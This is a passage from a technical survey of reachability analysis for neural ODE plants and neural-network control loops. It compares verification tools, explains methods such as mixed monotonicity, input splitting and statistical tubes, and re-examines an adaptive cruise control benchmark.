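Manzanas Lopez and colleagues measured these costs with NNVODE, an extension of NNV that uses star sets for linear neural ODEs and CORA for nonlinear ones. They limited each computation to two hours on a desktop computer.

Their first test used learned models of a damped oscillator with zero, one or two added dimensions. Because the trajectories of a neural ODE cannot cross, it needs extra dimensions to represent some functions. With ordinary zonotopes and fixed settings, the computation took 34.0 seconds with no added dimensions, 146.4 seconds with one and 441.0 seconds with two. The other three methods used adaptive settings, polynomial zonotopes, or both. Polynomial zonotopes also multiply the coefficients together, so they can represent curved sets. All three methods ran out of time with two added dimensions. Polynomial zonotopes with adaptive settings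 gave the smallest sets, but the differences are visible only when the plots are magnified.

The second test compared NNVODE with Flow\*, JuliaReach and GoTube, a tool that gives only a statistical guarantee. The times are in seconds:

| Model | States | Time covered | Flow\* | GoTube | JuliaReach | NNVODE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear spiral | 2 | 10 s | 4.0 | no result | 10.2 | 8.0 |
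| Nonlinear spiral | 2 | 10 s | timeout | 106.4 | 58.9 | 47.4 |
| Fixed-point attractor | 5 | 10 s | timeout | 140.2 | 28.4 | 7.5 |
| Cartpole | 12 | 2 s | timeout | 3,065.7 | 35.5 | 834.7 |

The two spirals have the same number of hidden neurons, and the main difference is that the nonlinear one applies tanh to them. This made both JuliaReach and NNVODE about six times slower. Flow\* was the fastest tool on the linear spiral but timed out on every nonlinear model. JuliaReach was more than 20 times as fast as NNVODE on the cartpole but nearly four times slower on the fixed-point attractor, a network whose states settle to a constant value. JuliaReach computed the smallest sets on every model except the linear spiral. The cartpole runs were less demanding in one respect, because each state was uncertain by only 0.0001, compared with 0.01 for the other models in the table.

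These figures are a weak basis for ranking the tools. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues write that they "are not experts on every tool", and they tried only about three to five combinations of settings per benchmark. The settings also differed greatly between tools. On the cartpole, JuliaReach used polynomials of order 5 in time and only order 1 in the starting state, which gives at most 78 terms per state. Flow\* used orders of 8, 20 and 30, and even the lowest of these allows the 203,490 terms mentioned above. The settings, rather than the tool, may therefore have caused some of the timeouts. They are a weaker explanation for the nonlinear spiral, which has only two states and where Flow\* could use an order as low as 6.

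The absolute times are also out of date, since both NNV and CORA have had major new versions. The effect of dimension is more likely to still hold. In a third test, on randomly generated networks, the number of states affected computing time more than the number of inputs and outputs did.

### Polynomials fitted to the whole set

CORA, Flow\* and JuliaReach rely on Taylor expansions, which match a function as closely as possible at one point, but a reachability tool needs a polynomial that is accurate across a whole set. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) showed that this mismatch sets a hard limit for networks.

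The function tanh is smooth on the real line, but over the complex numbers it becomes infinite at ±iπ/2. Its Taylor series converges only within the distance from the expansion point to the nearest such point. For tanh(w₁x) expanded at zero, this distance is π/(2|w₁|), or 0.79 for w₁ = 2 and 0.39 for w₁ = 4. If the set extends beyond this distance, raising the degree eventually increases the error. Large weights therefore increase the remainder and reduce the maximum width of the set on which the series converges.

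Xie and Alanwar replace the Taylor polynomial with a Chebyshev polynomial, which keeps the largest error over the whole interval close to the minimum possible. This removes the limit on the set's width, although wider sets need higher degrees. For the sigmoid function, whose values lie between 0 and 1, a Taylor polynomial of degree 10 is off by up to 3.46 on the interval from −4 to 4, while the Chebyshev polynomial of the same degree is off by at most 0.00044.

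In complete control loops the gain is much smaller. On non-polynomial systems, degree-4 Chebyshev polynomials allowed initial sets 1.02 to 1.67 times as wide as Taylor polynomials did. On published benchmarks with their original initial sets, the two methods agreed to eight digits because the sets were too small for the limit to matter. The methods gave identical results on polynomial plants, and Chebyshev polynomials gave no gain with ReLU networks. Earlier experiments had shown larger gains, which shrank once Xie and Alanwar improved the Taylor method used for comparison. A user of Taylor polynomials can also split the initial set, which took 1.4 to 3 times as many runs in their tests.

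None of these loops had a neural ODE as its plant. The closest case is an oscillator whose damping depends on a sigmoid function, and the gain there was 9 to 16%. The gain might be larger for a learned plant, since it contains many such functions and the tool has to bound them at every time step, but this is untested. The proofs cover only a discretised version of each system, computed with Runge-Kutta steps. Extending them to the continuous motion requires a bound on the discretisation error and an enclosure of the states between steps.

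### What no tool can decide

All these methods sometimes fail to give an answer, and better engineering cannot entirely prevent this. In *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) study a loop in which the plant just outputs its control input as the next state. The controller is a ReLU network with integer weights, three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers. They show that, even for a single starting state, no algorithm can decide for every such network whether a chosen output ever equals a given number.

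The proof makes the loop simulate a two-counter machine, a simple computer with a numbered list of instructions and two counters, which it can raise by one, lower by one or test for zero. The three numbers in the loop are the current line and the two counters, and the network carries out one instruction per control period. The loop reaches the target exactly when the program stops. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it stops, so none can decide for every loop whether it reaches the target. Because the plant only copies its input, the loop is just the network applied repeatedly, and it can also be read as a learned step map without a controller.

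The result applies only when time is unlimited. With one starting state and 50 control periods, running the loop is enough to determine whether it reaches the target. For a set of starting states and unlimited time, Schilling and Zimmermann prove that an algorithm can confirm every reachable target if a certain kind of automaton can describe the plant. Such plants include those that switch between several linear maps. The algorithm may run forever if the target is unreachable.

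A time limit makes the problem decidable but not easy. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, consider neural ODEs in five dimensions whose vector field is Lipschitz continuous and piecewise affine, meaning that it consists of linear pieces that join without jumps. They ask whether a discretised trajectory from a given convex set reaches another convex set within T steps. The difficulty depends on how T enters the problem:

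- If T is written in unary, so that the input is as long as the number of steps, the problem is NP-complete. A suitable starting state is quick to check, but no known algorithm finds one quickly in every case.
- If T is written in binary, so that 20 digits are enough for a million steps, the problem is NEXP-complete. No algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time.
- If there is no limit on T, the problem is undecidable.

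Bournez and colleagues think this explains why verification tools slow down as the time horizon grows. The theorem supports that explanation only loosely for trained plants, because it concerns the worst case, and the hard cases are vector fields constructed to imitate a computer. These fields also change from one unit of time to the next, while the vector field of a neural ODE model of a car stays the same. The discretisation alternates between two simpler equations in steps of length 1, which are coarse enough that its results can differ from the true continuous motion. It is an open question whether a fixed, continuous, piecewise affine vector field can imitate a computer in continuous time, and whether the hardness result extends to neural ODEs with tanh.

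## Interval bounds, input splitting and statistical tubes

Exact reachable sets can't be computed, and tight bounds are slow to compute, so some tools settle for looser bounds or weaker guarantees. Interval methods very quickly compute a loose box around the reachable states, and splitting the initial set into pieces recovers some of the lost precision. Statistical methods use sampled trajectories to build a tight tube, with a small chance that it misses some reachable states.

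### Lower and upper bounds as one trajectory

A box in n dimensions has n lower bounds and n upper bounds. Mixed monotonicity treats these 2n numbers as the state of one larger differential equation. A solver integrates that equation once, and the solution at time t gives the bounds of a box that contains R(t).

Take the plant

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + tanh(x₂)

dx₂/dt = −x₂ − tanh(x₁)

A larger x₂ raises the rate of x₁, while a larger x₁ lowers the rate of x₂. With L for the lower bounds and H for the upper bounds, the larger equation is

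dL₁/dt = −L₁ + tanh(L₂)

dL₂/dt = −L₂ − tanh(H₁)

dH₁/dt = −H₁ + tanh(H₂)

dH₂/dt = −H₂ − tanh(L₁)

The lower bound of x₂ uses the upper bound of x₁, because a larger x₁ makes x₂ fall faster. A trajectory that fell below L₂ would first have to touch it. At that moment, x₂ would change at the rate −L₂ − tanh(x₁), which is no lower than the rate of L₂ because x₁ is at most H₁. The trajectory therefore cannot cross L₂, and the same argument works for the other three bounds.

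For a general vector field g, the method needs a decomposition function D(x, y). Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel (2025), in *Mixed Monotonicity Reachability Analysis of Neural ODE*, give three conditions for it:

- D(x, x) = g(x).
- Component i of D never falls when a coordinate of x other than xᵢ rises.
- No component of D rises when a coordinate of y rises.

The bounds then follow dL/dt = D(L, H) and dH/dt = D(H, L).

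In a trained network, the effect of one variable on another often changes sign between states, in which case the method adds a correction. Suppose the derivative of g₁ with respect to x₂ lies between −0.2 and 1. The lower bound of x₁ can follow g₁(L₁, L₂) − 0.2(H₂ − L₂), which is safe even where the derivative is negative. The method adds the same term to the upper bound's equation, so the box widens.

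To find the range of each derivative, the tool has to bound the Jacobian, the matrix of all derivatives ∂gᵢ/∂xⱼ, over every state the plant can reach, but those states are what the computation is meant to find. The verification tool TNODEV therefore first uses CORA to compute a reachable tube, then bounds the Jacobian over that tube with interval arithmetic. The example above needs no prior tube because tanh increases everywhere and the signs of the derivatives never change.

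The method also extends to control loops. Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023), in *Interval reachability of nonlinear dynamical systems with neural network controllers*, combine a decomposition function for the plant with separately computed bounds on the controller's output. *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) also includes lower and upper bounds on the disturbance in the embedding.

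### How loose the box can get

Suppose the plant above starts with both variables between −0.1 and 0.1. By symmetry, all four bounds keep the same distance b from zero, and

db/dt = −b + tanh(b)

For small b, the two terms almost cancel. After five seconds, the box still reaches from −0.098 to 0.098, although every trajectory has spiralled to within 0.001 of the origin. The wrapping effect appears again, now in continuous time, because the plant rotates its states while it shrinks them.

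Interval bounds can also fail completely. In a test by Shen and Chou on the physical equations of a quadrotor, the interval tool immrax was slightly faster than their own Taylor-model tool but gave much looser sets. In up to 95% of cases, numerical overflow made immrax's tube infinitely large.

A designer can reduce the problem before verification by building a network that suits interval bounds. Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026), in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*, write a network as the difference of two subnetworks, Φ₊ − Φ₋, whose outputs never decrease when an input increases. The network's output over a box is then at least Φ₊(lower corner) − Φ₋(upper corner). Swapping the corners gives the upper bound, and neither bound requires a prior tube or correction.

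The tightness of these bounds depends on how the function is divided between the subnetworks. Fingerhut and colleagues give the example 1 − |x − 1| for x between 0 and 2, whose true values run from 0 to 1. One division gives bounds of −2 and 2, and another gives −1 and 1. No division can give narrower bounds than the second, because their width is at least the function's total rise and fall, which here is 2.

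They therefore add the width of the bounds to the training loss. On a model of connected tanks, a small weight on this term cut the width from 1.88 times the sampled range to the sampled range itself, while the accuracy score R² fell only from 0.9999 to 0.9998. A weight 100 times larger lowered R² to 0.86.

The design works best for deep networks. With two layers, the bounds were 5.9 times as wide as the sampled range, compared with 1.08 times for zonotopes on an ordinary network. With eight layers, they were tighter than the zonotope bounds. Learned plants have mostly been shallow, which limits the benefit. Fingerhut and colleagues tested repeated time steps only on the tanks, where a rise in one variable never lowers another's rate of change. That is the easiest case for intervals. They also used a step map rather than a neural ODE.

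### Splitting the starting set

A smaller starting set gives a tighter box. For the rotating plant, cutting the starting square into four and combining the four results gives a box that extends to about 0.05 after five seconds, instead of 0.098. Reducing this to 0.01 takes about 11 pieces along each axis, or 121 in total. With 12 variables, the same number per axis would mean more than three trillion pieces, so the cuts have to be chosen carefully.

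Sayed and colleagues built TNODEV around this idea. It works as follows:

1. Simulate trajectories from the corners, the centre and random points of the starting set. If one violates the property, return FALSIFIED with that trajectory as the counterexample.
2. Compute a box for the starting set with mixed monotonicity. If the box lies inside the safe set, this piece is finished.
3. Otherwise cut the piece in two along one dimension and repeat step 2 for each half, in parallel where possible.
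4. Return SAFE when every piece is finished, or UNKNOWN if the limit on iterations or time comes first.

An ordinary numerical solver integrates the bounds, so strictly speaking a SAFE verdict also assumes that the solver's error is negligible.

On a single call, without splitting, Sayed and colleagues compared TNODEV with NNV 2.0 and CORA. The width below is the side of a cube with the same volume as the computed set:

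| Tool | Spiral, time | Spiral, width | Attractor, time | Attractor, width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TNODEV | 0.30 s | 2.031 | 0.32 s | 0.030 |
| NNV 2.0 | 4.20 s | 0.507 | 2.16 s | 0.040 |
| CORA | 24.99 s | 0.467 | 12.34 s | 0.022 |

On the nonlinear spiral, TNODEV was 14 times faster than NNV 2.0 and 83 times faster than CORA, but its set was about four times as wide. The spiral rotates its states, as in the example above. On the five-dimensional attractor, the reachable set is closer to a box, and the loss of tightness was much smaller. TNODEV appears tighter than NNV 2.0 there, but the volume given for NNV 2.0 is that of a box drawn around its star set, and the star set may be smaller.

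The speed advantage probably shrinks in a full proof. With its best splitting rule, TNODEV proved a property of the nonlinear spiral in three iterations, which should take about one second at 0.30 seconds each but took 10.78 seconds. The prior tube from CORA may account for much of the difference, because Sayed and colleagues don't include it in the work of a single call. They list only bounding the Jacobian, building the decomposition and integrating once.

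TNODEV offers three rules for choosing where to cut:

- **Widest side.** Cut the longest side of the piece. This naive rule needs no extra computation.
- **Sensitivity.** Multiply the length of each side by the largest absolute derivative in the matching column of the Jacobian, and cut where the product is largest. This favours variables that strongly affect the rates of others.
- **Width gradient.** Shift the piece slightly along each dimension, recompute the box every time, and cut where its total width changes most. Each cut needs n extra reachability calls.

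The table gives the number of iterations and the total time for each rule:

| Model | States | Widest side | Sensitivity | Width gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear spiral | 2 | 31 (6.8 s) | 29 (6.5 s) | no proof in 5,000 |
| Nonlinear spiral | 2 | 5 (15.6 s) | 3 (10.8 s) | 11 (47.0 s) |
| Attractor | 5 | 17 (53.8 s) | 9 (34.5 s) | 3 (53.8 s) |
| Cartpole | 12 | 2,037 (164 s) | 63 (56 s) | no proof in 5,000 |

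The benefit of a good splitting rule is clearest on the cartpole. Its starting set is equally wide in all 12 dimensions, so the side lengths don't indicate where to cut. The naive rule ended with 1,019 pieces, while the sensitivity rule needed 32. The running time fell by a factor of three, much less than the number of iterations did.

The width gradient rule needed the fewest iterations on the attractor but found no proof for the linear spiral, even with 5,000 iterations. Sayed and colleagues suggest that local estimates lead the rule to make poor cuts. A more specific explanation is that, for a linear model, the width of the computed box depends only on the size of the piece, not its position. The gradient is therefore zero apart from numerical noise and cannot guide the choice of where to cut.

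Splitting can also improve tighter methods. Shen and Chou used eight pieces to reduce the volume of a computed tube from 91.94 to 27.56. A graphics processor handled the pieces in parallel, so the time rose only from 2.1 to 4.8 milliseconds. But more pieces do not always help much. For a robot arm with ten joints and 40 states, 512 pieces reduced the computed horizontal range of the hand from 0.84 to 0.74, while sampled trajectories covered 0.48. On the quadrotor, immrax's sets stayed very loose even with 64 pieces.

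In 2025 Sayed and colleagues described interval bounds for neural ODEs as particularly suited to high-dimensional applications, but their later tests only partly support this. They used their tool, TNODEV, to try to verify image classifiers whose middle section is a linear neural ODE with 676 or 1,690 states. With every pixel uncertain, mixed monotonicity verified no image within the limits, which they attribute to the wrapping effect. They then replaced mixed monotonicity with the exact linear solution, still enclosed in a box. On the larger classifier this took 0.83 seconds per image and verified 30 of 50, while NNV 2.0 took 166 seconds and verified all 50. With twice the pixel uncertainty, TNODEV verified one image out of 50.

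### Following only the edge

A tool can also propagate only the boundary of the starting set and fill in the region that the result encloses. This works because trajectories of a neural ODE never cross, so each final state comes from exactly one starting state. The map from starting states to final states is also continuous in both directions, so it sends the boundary of a set to the boundary of its image and the interior to the interior.

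The boundary of an n-dimensional box consists of 2n faces. Each face has one variable fixed, so it is a smaller set than the whole box and the tool can enclose it more tightly, but this requires 2n computations instead of one.

Sayed and colleagues tested this in 2025. The first two columns of figures are a tightness score, where lower is tighter. For the attractor it refers to the first two of its five variables:

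| Method | Spiral, score | Attractor, score | Spiral, time | Attractor, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA, whole set | 1.61 | 1.33 | 19.64 s | 13.22 s |
| CORA, edge only | 1.15 | 1.18 | 70.83 s | 109.1 s |
| Mixed monotonicity, whole set | 24.59 | 2.29 | 0.66 s | 0.83 s |
| Mixed monotonicity, edge only | 12.05 | 2.29 | 2.84 s | 7.06 s |

With CORA, following the edge gave the tightest sets in the comparison but took about four to eight times as long. With mixed monotonicity, it halved the score on the spiral and made no difference on the attractor. Dividing the time horizon into many short steps was less worthwhile for mixed monotonicity, since the spiral took 63 seconds and the set was exactly as loose as before.

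Some of the speed-ups that Sayed and colleagues report are based on unequal comparisons. They state that mixed monotonicity was 131 times faster than CORA on the attractor, but they compare CORA's slow edge computation with the fast whole-set version of their own method. When both methods use the whole set, mixed monotonicity is 16 times faster.

Edge propagation relies on invertibility. The plant's motion is invertible for a fixed command, but the closed loop may not be. For example, suppose the plant is dx/dt = u, the control period is one second, and the controller sets u = x² − x at the start of each period. After one period the state is x + (x² − x) = x². If x starts between −1 and 1, both ends of the interval arrive at 1, while the states inside cover the range from 0 to 1. A tool that followed only the ends would return the single point 1.

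### Tubes with a confidence level

Stochastic Lagrangian reachability also follows only the edge of the initial set, but samples it instead of enclosing it. Gruenbacher, Hasani and colleagues (2020), in *On the Verification of Neural ODEs with Stochastic Guarantees*, start from a ball of initial states. At each chosen time, they enclose the reachable set in an ellipsoid centred on the trajectory that started at the ball's centre. They choose the ellipsoid's shape to keep its volume small, so only the radius remains to be found. The radius must be at least the greatest distance between the central trajectory and any other at that time, measured in the metric that defines the ellipsoid's shape.

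This turns reachability into a search for a maximum over the surface of the ball. The algorithm draws random points on the surface, simulates their trajectories and improves each point by gradient steps towards a larger distance. For the gradient it needs the matrix F of derivatives of the current state with respect to the starting state, which obeys

dF/dt = (∂g/∂x) F

and begins as the identity matrix. The solver computes F forwards along with the trajectory, so there is no backward pass like the one used in training. Gruenbacher and colleagues estimate that this halves the running time of the optimisation.

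Samples alone cannot rule out a larger distance somewhere between them. The algorithm therefore uses interval arithmetic to compute a local Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the distance can change near a sample. Suppose the largest distance found so far is 0.050, and the user allows a tolerance factor of 1.1, which sets the radius at 0.055. Suppose also that one sample has a distance of 0.045, and that near it the distance changes by at most 0.5 per unit moved along the surface. Then every point in the small cap of the surface within (0.055 − 0.045)/0.5 = 0.02 of the sample has a distance no greater than the radius.

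If the caps covered the whole surface, the result would be a proof. The algorithm stops earlier, once it has drawn enough random samples that at least one cap probably covers the worst point. For example, if a two-dimensional initial ball has radius 0.1 and every cap extends at least 0.01 in each direction, each random sample has a 3.2% chance of landing close enough to the worst point for its cap to cover it. After 143 samples, the chance that at least one cap covers the worst point is 99%.

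The number of samples needed grows slowly with the confidence level but rapidly with the dimension. In this example, 99.99% confidence requires 285 samples, and a failure probability of one in a billion requires about 640. In 12 dimensions, caps of the same relative size would require about four trillion samples for 99% confidence. GoTube, which extends the method to longer time horizons, nevertheless finished the 12-dimensional cartpole in the 2022 comparison of tools, so caps can be much larger in practice. The iteration bound that Gruenbacher and colleagues prove likewise grows with the logarithm of 1/γ, where γ is the allowed failure probability, and exponentially with the dimension.

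### What the probability refers to

Only the algorithm's choice of sample points is random. The plant model, the set of starting states and the true reachable set are fixed, so a given ellipsoid either contains every trajectory at the time in question or does not. A confidence of 99% means that if engineers repeated the computation many times with new random samples, at least 99% of the ellipsoids would contain every trajectory at that time. It does not mean that 99% of trajectories stay inside the ellipsoid, or that the machine is safe on 99% of its runs.

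Gruenbacher and colleagues state the confidence for one time point. If a tube consists of 100 ellipsoids, each with a 1% probability of being wrong, the probability that at least one is wrong could be as high as 100%. For 99% confidence in the whole tube, each ellipsoid needs 99.99%. The tube also covers only the chosen times, so a proof for a plant would need a separate argument about the motion between them.

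Researchers disagree about whether such a tube is good enough for safety. Sayed and colleagues accept it for monitoring a system while it runs, but not for safety-critical proofs, where they consider any chance of missing an unsafe behaviour unacceptable. One reason to agree is that if the tube misses a dangerous starting state, the machine is in danger every time it starts there. The stated confidence also becomes meaningless if an engineer repeats the computation until the tube avoids the unsafe set.

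Gruenbacher and colleagues answer that the wrapping effect keeps deterministic methods from practical use. Their method avoids it by computing each ellipsoid from trajectories that start in the original ball rather than from the previous ellipsoid. In 2020 they knew of no tool that had been successfully applied to neural ODEs. Their argument is weaker now that several sound tools handle the same small models, but it still applies where those tools time out or return a set too large to prove anything.

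A better argument for statistical tubes is that they can reach higher confidence with few extra samples. At a failure probability of one in a billion, an error in the software or the plant model is far more likely to cause a wrong result than an unlucky sample. For a learned plant, the bound on the model error may itself be statistical, and then even a sound tube supports a conclusion only at some confidence level. A statistical tube adds its own failure probability to that of the bound, but in low dimensions a few hundred extra samples can make the addition negligible.

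## Closing the loop: the adaptive cruise control experiment

The methods described so far compute reachable sets for a neural ODE on its own. In a control loop, the tool also has to pass sets back and forth between the plant and the controller, once per control period. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues did this in 2022 for adaptive cruise control. They combined one controller with each of three models of the same two cars and compared the results. Two of the models were learned.

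### One control period

At the start of the cruise control experiment, the distance between the cars is 79 to 100 metres, the relative speed is 1.8 to 2.2 metres per second, and the ego car's speed is 30 to 30.2 metres per second. In each period, the tool computes the controller's inputs from the current set of states and bounds the commands that the network can give. It then attaches these commands to the states, moves the set of pairs (x, u) forward by 0.1 seconds with u held constant, and discards the old commands.

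Whether the controller's output is held constant between time steps can change the verification result. In the competition's single pendulum benchmark, the controller has to bring a pendulum into a given range of angles within half a second. Sasaki and colleagues report that CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved this for a controller that acts every 0.05 seconds. The fourth tool, immrax, models the same controller as acting continuously, and a trajectory from one corner of the initial set then reaches the range too late.

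The tool can lose precision as soon as it computes the controller's inputs. If it stores them as separate intervals, it allows an ego speed of 30.2 metres per second together with a relative speed of 2.2. The lead car would then be moving at 32.4, although its speed is at most 32.2. The tool can lose more precision when it attaches the commands to the states.

### Keeping each state with its own command

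Take the plant dx/dt = −x + u with a control period of 0.1 seconds and a controller that sets u = −x at each sample. Over one period, with u constant, the solution is

x(0.1) = 0.905 x(0) + 0.095 u

Let x start between 0.8 and 1.2, so that u lies between −1.2 and −0.8. A tool that treats these two intervals as independent has to allow the lowest state with the lowest command and the highest state with the highest command, so its interval for x(0.1) is [0.610, 1.010]. But the controller never gives the command −1.2 at x = 0.8. Substituting u = −x(0) gives x(0.1) = 0.810 x(0), so the true interval is [0.648, 0.972].

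The true interval is 19% narrower than the starting one, but the independent interval is still 0.4 wide and stays that wide in every later period, because 0.905 and 0.095 add up to 1. After 50 periods, every real trajectory is within 0.00004 of zero, but the independent interval still runs from −0.2 to 0.2. With a stronger controller, u = −2x, the true interval shrinks by 29% per period, but the independent one grows by 9.5% per period and is about 38 wide after 50 periods.

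Tools avoid this by writing the state and the command in terms of the same coefficient. With α between −1 and 1,

x = 1 + 0.2α and u = −1 − 0.2α

so after one period x = 0.810 + 0.162α, which is the true interval again. A real network is not exactly linear, so the tool approximates its output by a linear function and adds an error term with a coefficient of its own. If the network's output differs from −x by up to 0.01, the result widens only to [0.647, 0.973], because the tool treats only the error as independent of the state.

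CROWN-Reach computes linear bounds on the network's output and combines them symbolically with the Taylor models that Flow\* uses for the plant. ReachNN uses polynomials for the same purpose.

Zhang and colleagues avoid the handover. Their tool, DeepNNC, treats the whole loop as a single function from the starting state to the state at time t and searches for that function's minimum and maximum. Each run of the loop pairs every state with its own command. Because the tool only has to run the loop, it could use a neural ODE plant without modification.

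To rule out more extreme values between the runs it has tried, DeepNNC needs a Lipschitz constant for the loop. Zhang and colleagues prove that one exists. In one control period δ, the distance between two trajectories grows by at most a factor of

(1 + LᵤL_N δ) · e^(Lₓδ)

where Lₓ and Lᵤ limit how strongly the vector field reacts to the state and the input, and L_N does the same for the network. In the example with u = −x, all three are 1. The factor is then 1.22 per period, or about 17,000 over 50 periods, even though the real trajectories converge. DeepNNC instead estimates the constant from the steepest slope between neighbouring runs, multiplied by a safety factor. Zhang and colleagues call the method sound, but this holds only if the estimate is high enough, and a finite number of runs cannot guarantee that.

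Even tools that keep the dependence add some padding in every period, so systems with short control periods are hard to verify. The competition's cartpole benchmark, which has an analytic plant, runs for 10 seconds with a control period of 0.02 seconds, so it needs 500 handovers. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that this is one reason most tools fail on it. CORA succeeded only when each side of the initial set was cut to 40% of its original length.

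### Three models of the same cars

In *Verification of Closed-loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues (2019) published the cruise control benchmark with four controllers, which have 3, 5, 7 and 10 hidden layers. They used NNV to verify the one with five hidden layers in 305 seconds.

The 2022 experiment used the same scenario: the lead car brakes, and the ego car has to keep a gap of at least 10 + 1.4v metres for five seconds. All three plants keep the known equations for position and velocity. They differ only in how they compute the rate of change of the two accelerations:

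- The original plant uses the physical equation, including air drag.
- The linear learned plant uses a network with 20 hidden neurons and no activation functions.
- The tanh learned plant uses a network with ten hidden neurons and tanh as its activation function.

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues trained both networks on simulated data. Their inputs are the two accelerations and the two commands, so neither can represent air drag that varies with speed. The resulting error is small. As the lead car slows from 32 to about 23 metres per second, its drag term falls from 0.10 to 0.05 metres per second cubed. A constant drag term halfway between these values is off by at most about 0.025, which changes the car's predicted position by no more than 13 centimetres in five seconds.

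Each network has four outputs, although the plant needs only two rates of change. Sayed and colleagues, who reused both plants in 2026, write the other two outputs as the rates of change of the commands. These should be exactly zero because the controller holds its command constant during each control period, but the printed equations don't force them to be. If the trained values differ from zero, the commands drift within each period.

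The two papers also describe the tanh network differently. In the 2022 description, the output layer applies tanh too, while Sayed and colleagues give a linear output layer and their text implies 20 hidden neurons instead of ten. The output layer could matter a great deal because tanh only takes values between −1 and 1. Without rescaling, acceleration could change at no more than 1 metre per second cubed, but the physical equation gives −4.1 for the lead car when it starts to brake. The learned lead car would take at least two seconds to reach full braking and would be about four metres too far ahead after five seconds, making the gap too large. Anyone reusing this plant would need to check the published code and weights to see which description is correct.

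### The 2022 results

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues proved the loop safe with all three plants:

| Plant | Time | Size of reachable set |
|---|---|---|
| Original equations | 14.9 s | Smallest |
| Linear learned plant | 0.86 s | Largest |
| Tanh learned plant | 998.7 s | In between |

All three plants represent the same cars and were tested with the same controller and initial set, yet the slowest proof took about 1,160 times as long as the fastest. Computing time therefore depends heavily on the form of the learned model, not only on the physics behind it. The difference arises because the linear plant has an exact solution, which NNVODE computes with star sets, while the tanh plant needs CORA's step-by-step approximation. The number of neurons does not explain the difference, since the slower network has fewer of them according to the 2022 description.

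The linear plant's speed is not a reason to learn the plant, however, because replacing the air drag with a constant also makes the physical equations linear, with the same error of at most about 13 centimetres for the lead car. The cruise control example in the NNV manual uses a linear plant with a 6 × 6 matrix, without any learning.

It is less clear why the linear learned plant had the largest reachable set. Computing its motion adds almost no padding at the sample times, so the learned equation may itself spread the trajectories further apart. Or the computation may have lost some of the link between states and commands. Simulating many trajectories of each plant would help separate these explanations, since simulated trajectories contain no padding. In either case, a smaller set does not mean a more accurate model.

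The safety requirement is also easy to meet. Suppose the ego car holds its highest starting speed, 30.2 metres per second, without responding to the lead car. In the worst case the gap starts at 79 metres. Over five seconds the ego car covers 151 metres and the braking lead car about 139, which leaves a gap of 67 metres. The required minimum at that speed is 52.3 metres, so the ego car still has almost 15 metres to spare. It would have to accelerate at roughly 0.75 metres per second squared for the whole five seconds to violate the requirement.

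With a margin this large, even a poor model can lead to the right verdict. If the equation for the lead car's acceleration were wrong by a constant 2.5 metres per second cubed, more than half of its true value at the start of braking, the model would end up placing the lead car about 13 metres too far back. An ego car that held its speed would still pass the safety check. The three matching verdicts are therefore weak evidence that the learned plants are accurate. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues describe the three reachable sets as largely similar, which is somewhat better evidence. However, they do not bound the model error, so the proofs do not establish that the real car is safe.

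### The 2026 repeat

Sayed and colleagues verified both learned plants again with TNODEV, which uses interval bounds and splits the initial set where necessary. With the original initial set, a single reachability computation was enough. To test the splitting, they widened the ranges of starting speeds tenfold, to 31–33 metres per second for the lead car and 29–31 for the ego car. The wider ranges make the problem harder because an ego car that holds its highest speed now has less than five metres to spare.

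The table shows the total time for each splitting rule and the number of pieces in the finished proof:

| Splitting rule | Linear learned plant | Tanh learned plant |
|---|---|---|
| Widest side | 4.78 min, 8 pieces | 20.03 min, 21 pieces |
| Sensitivity | 2.72 min, 4 pieces | 29.61 min, 19 pieces |
| Width gradient | no proof in 120 min | no proof in 120 min |

The best times are 2.72 minutes for the linear plant and 20.03 minutes for the tanh plant. These are longer than the 2022 times, although Sayed and colleagues used a newer processor with 16 cores. The initial set, the method and the hardware all changed, so TNODEV is not necessarily the slower tool.

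Comparing the two plants within each experiment is more useful. In 2022 the tanh plant took about 1,160 times as long as the linear one, but in 2026 only about seven times as long. Most of the remaining difference comes from the larger number of pieces for the tanh plant. With the widest-side rule, TNODEV averaged 19 seconds per set examined for the linear plant and 29 seconds for the tanh plant. TNODEV uses the same interval method for both plants and does not use the exact linear solution here, so much of the 2022 gap probably came from NNVODE's special method for linear plants.

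The width gradient rule did not verify any piece of either plant. Sayed and colleagues attribute this to the extra reachability computations the rule needs for every cut. That cannot be the main reason for the linear plant, where the rule got through 1,087 iterations and the sensitivity rule needed only seven. The rule must have been cutting in the wrong places, possibly because it ignores how wide the set is in each direction. Both accelerations start at exactly zero, so cutting along either of them produces two copies of the same set.

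Like the 2022 experiment, this one does not bound the error of the learned plant models. With the wider range of speeds, a smaller model error could change the verdict, so the missing bound matters more.

### Plant models in the yearly competition

These two experiments appear to provide the only published proofs about a neural ODE plant driven by a neural network controller with a fixed control period, and both use the same trained plants. The cartpole that Sayed and colleagues verified does not count because only its controller is learned. Shen and Chou also compute reachable sets for learned plants, but they use them to plan robot movements.

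The yearly competition has not filled this gap. The 2025 edition, described in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025), used the same 12 benchmarks as the 2026 edition, all with analytic plants. NNV took part in 2025, and the report lists neural ODEs among the models NNV supports, but no benchmark used one. NNV did not take part in 2026.

The competition does give current times for the original cruise control plant, measured on the same hardware in both years:

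| Tool | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 3.09 s | 3.18 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 2.53 s | 2.92 s |
| JuliaReach | 0.64 s | 0.49 s |
| immrax (continuous feedback) | 0.07 s | 0.12 s |
| NNV | 26.75 s | did not take part |

JuliaReach now verifies the original equations, with air drag, in less time than NNVODE needed for the linear learned plant in 2022. The machines differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the linear plant's advantage was partly due to the tools available then. The learned plants have no comparable current times because the other tools have not been run on them.

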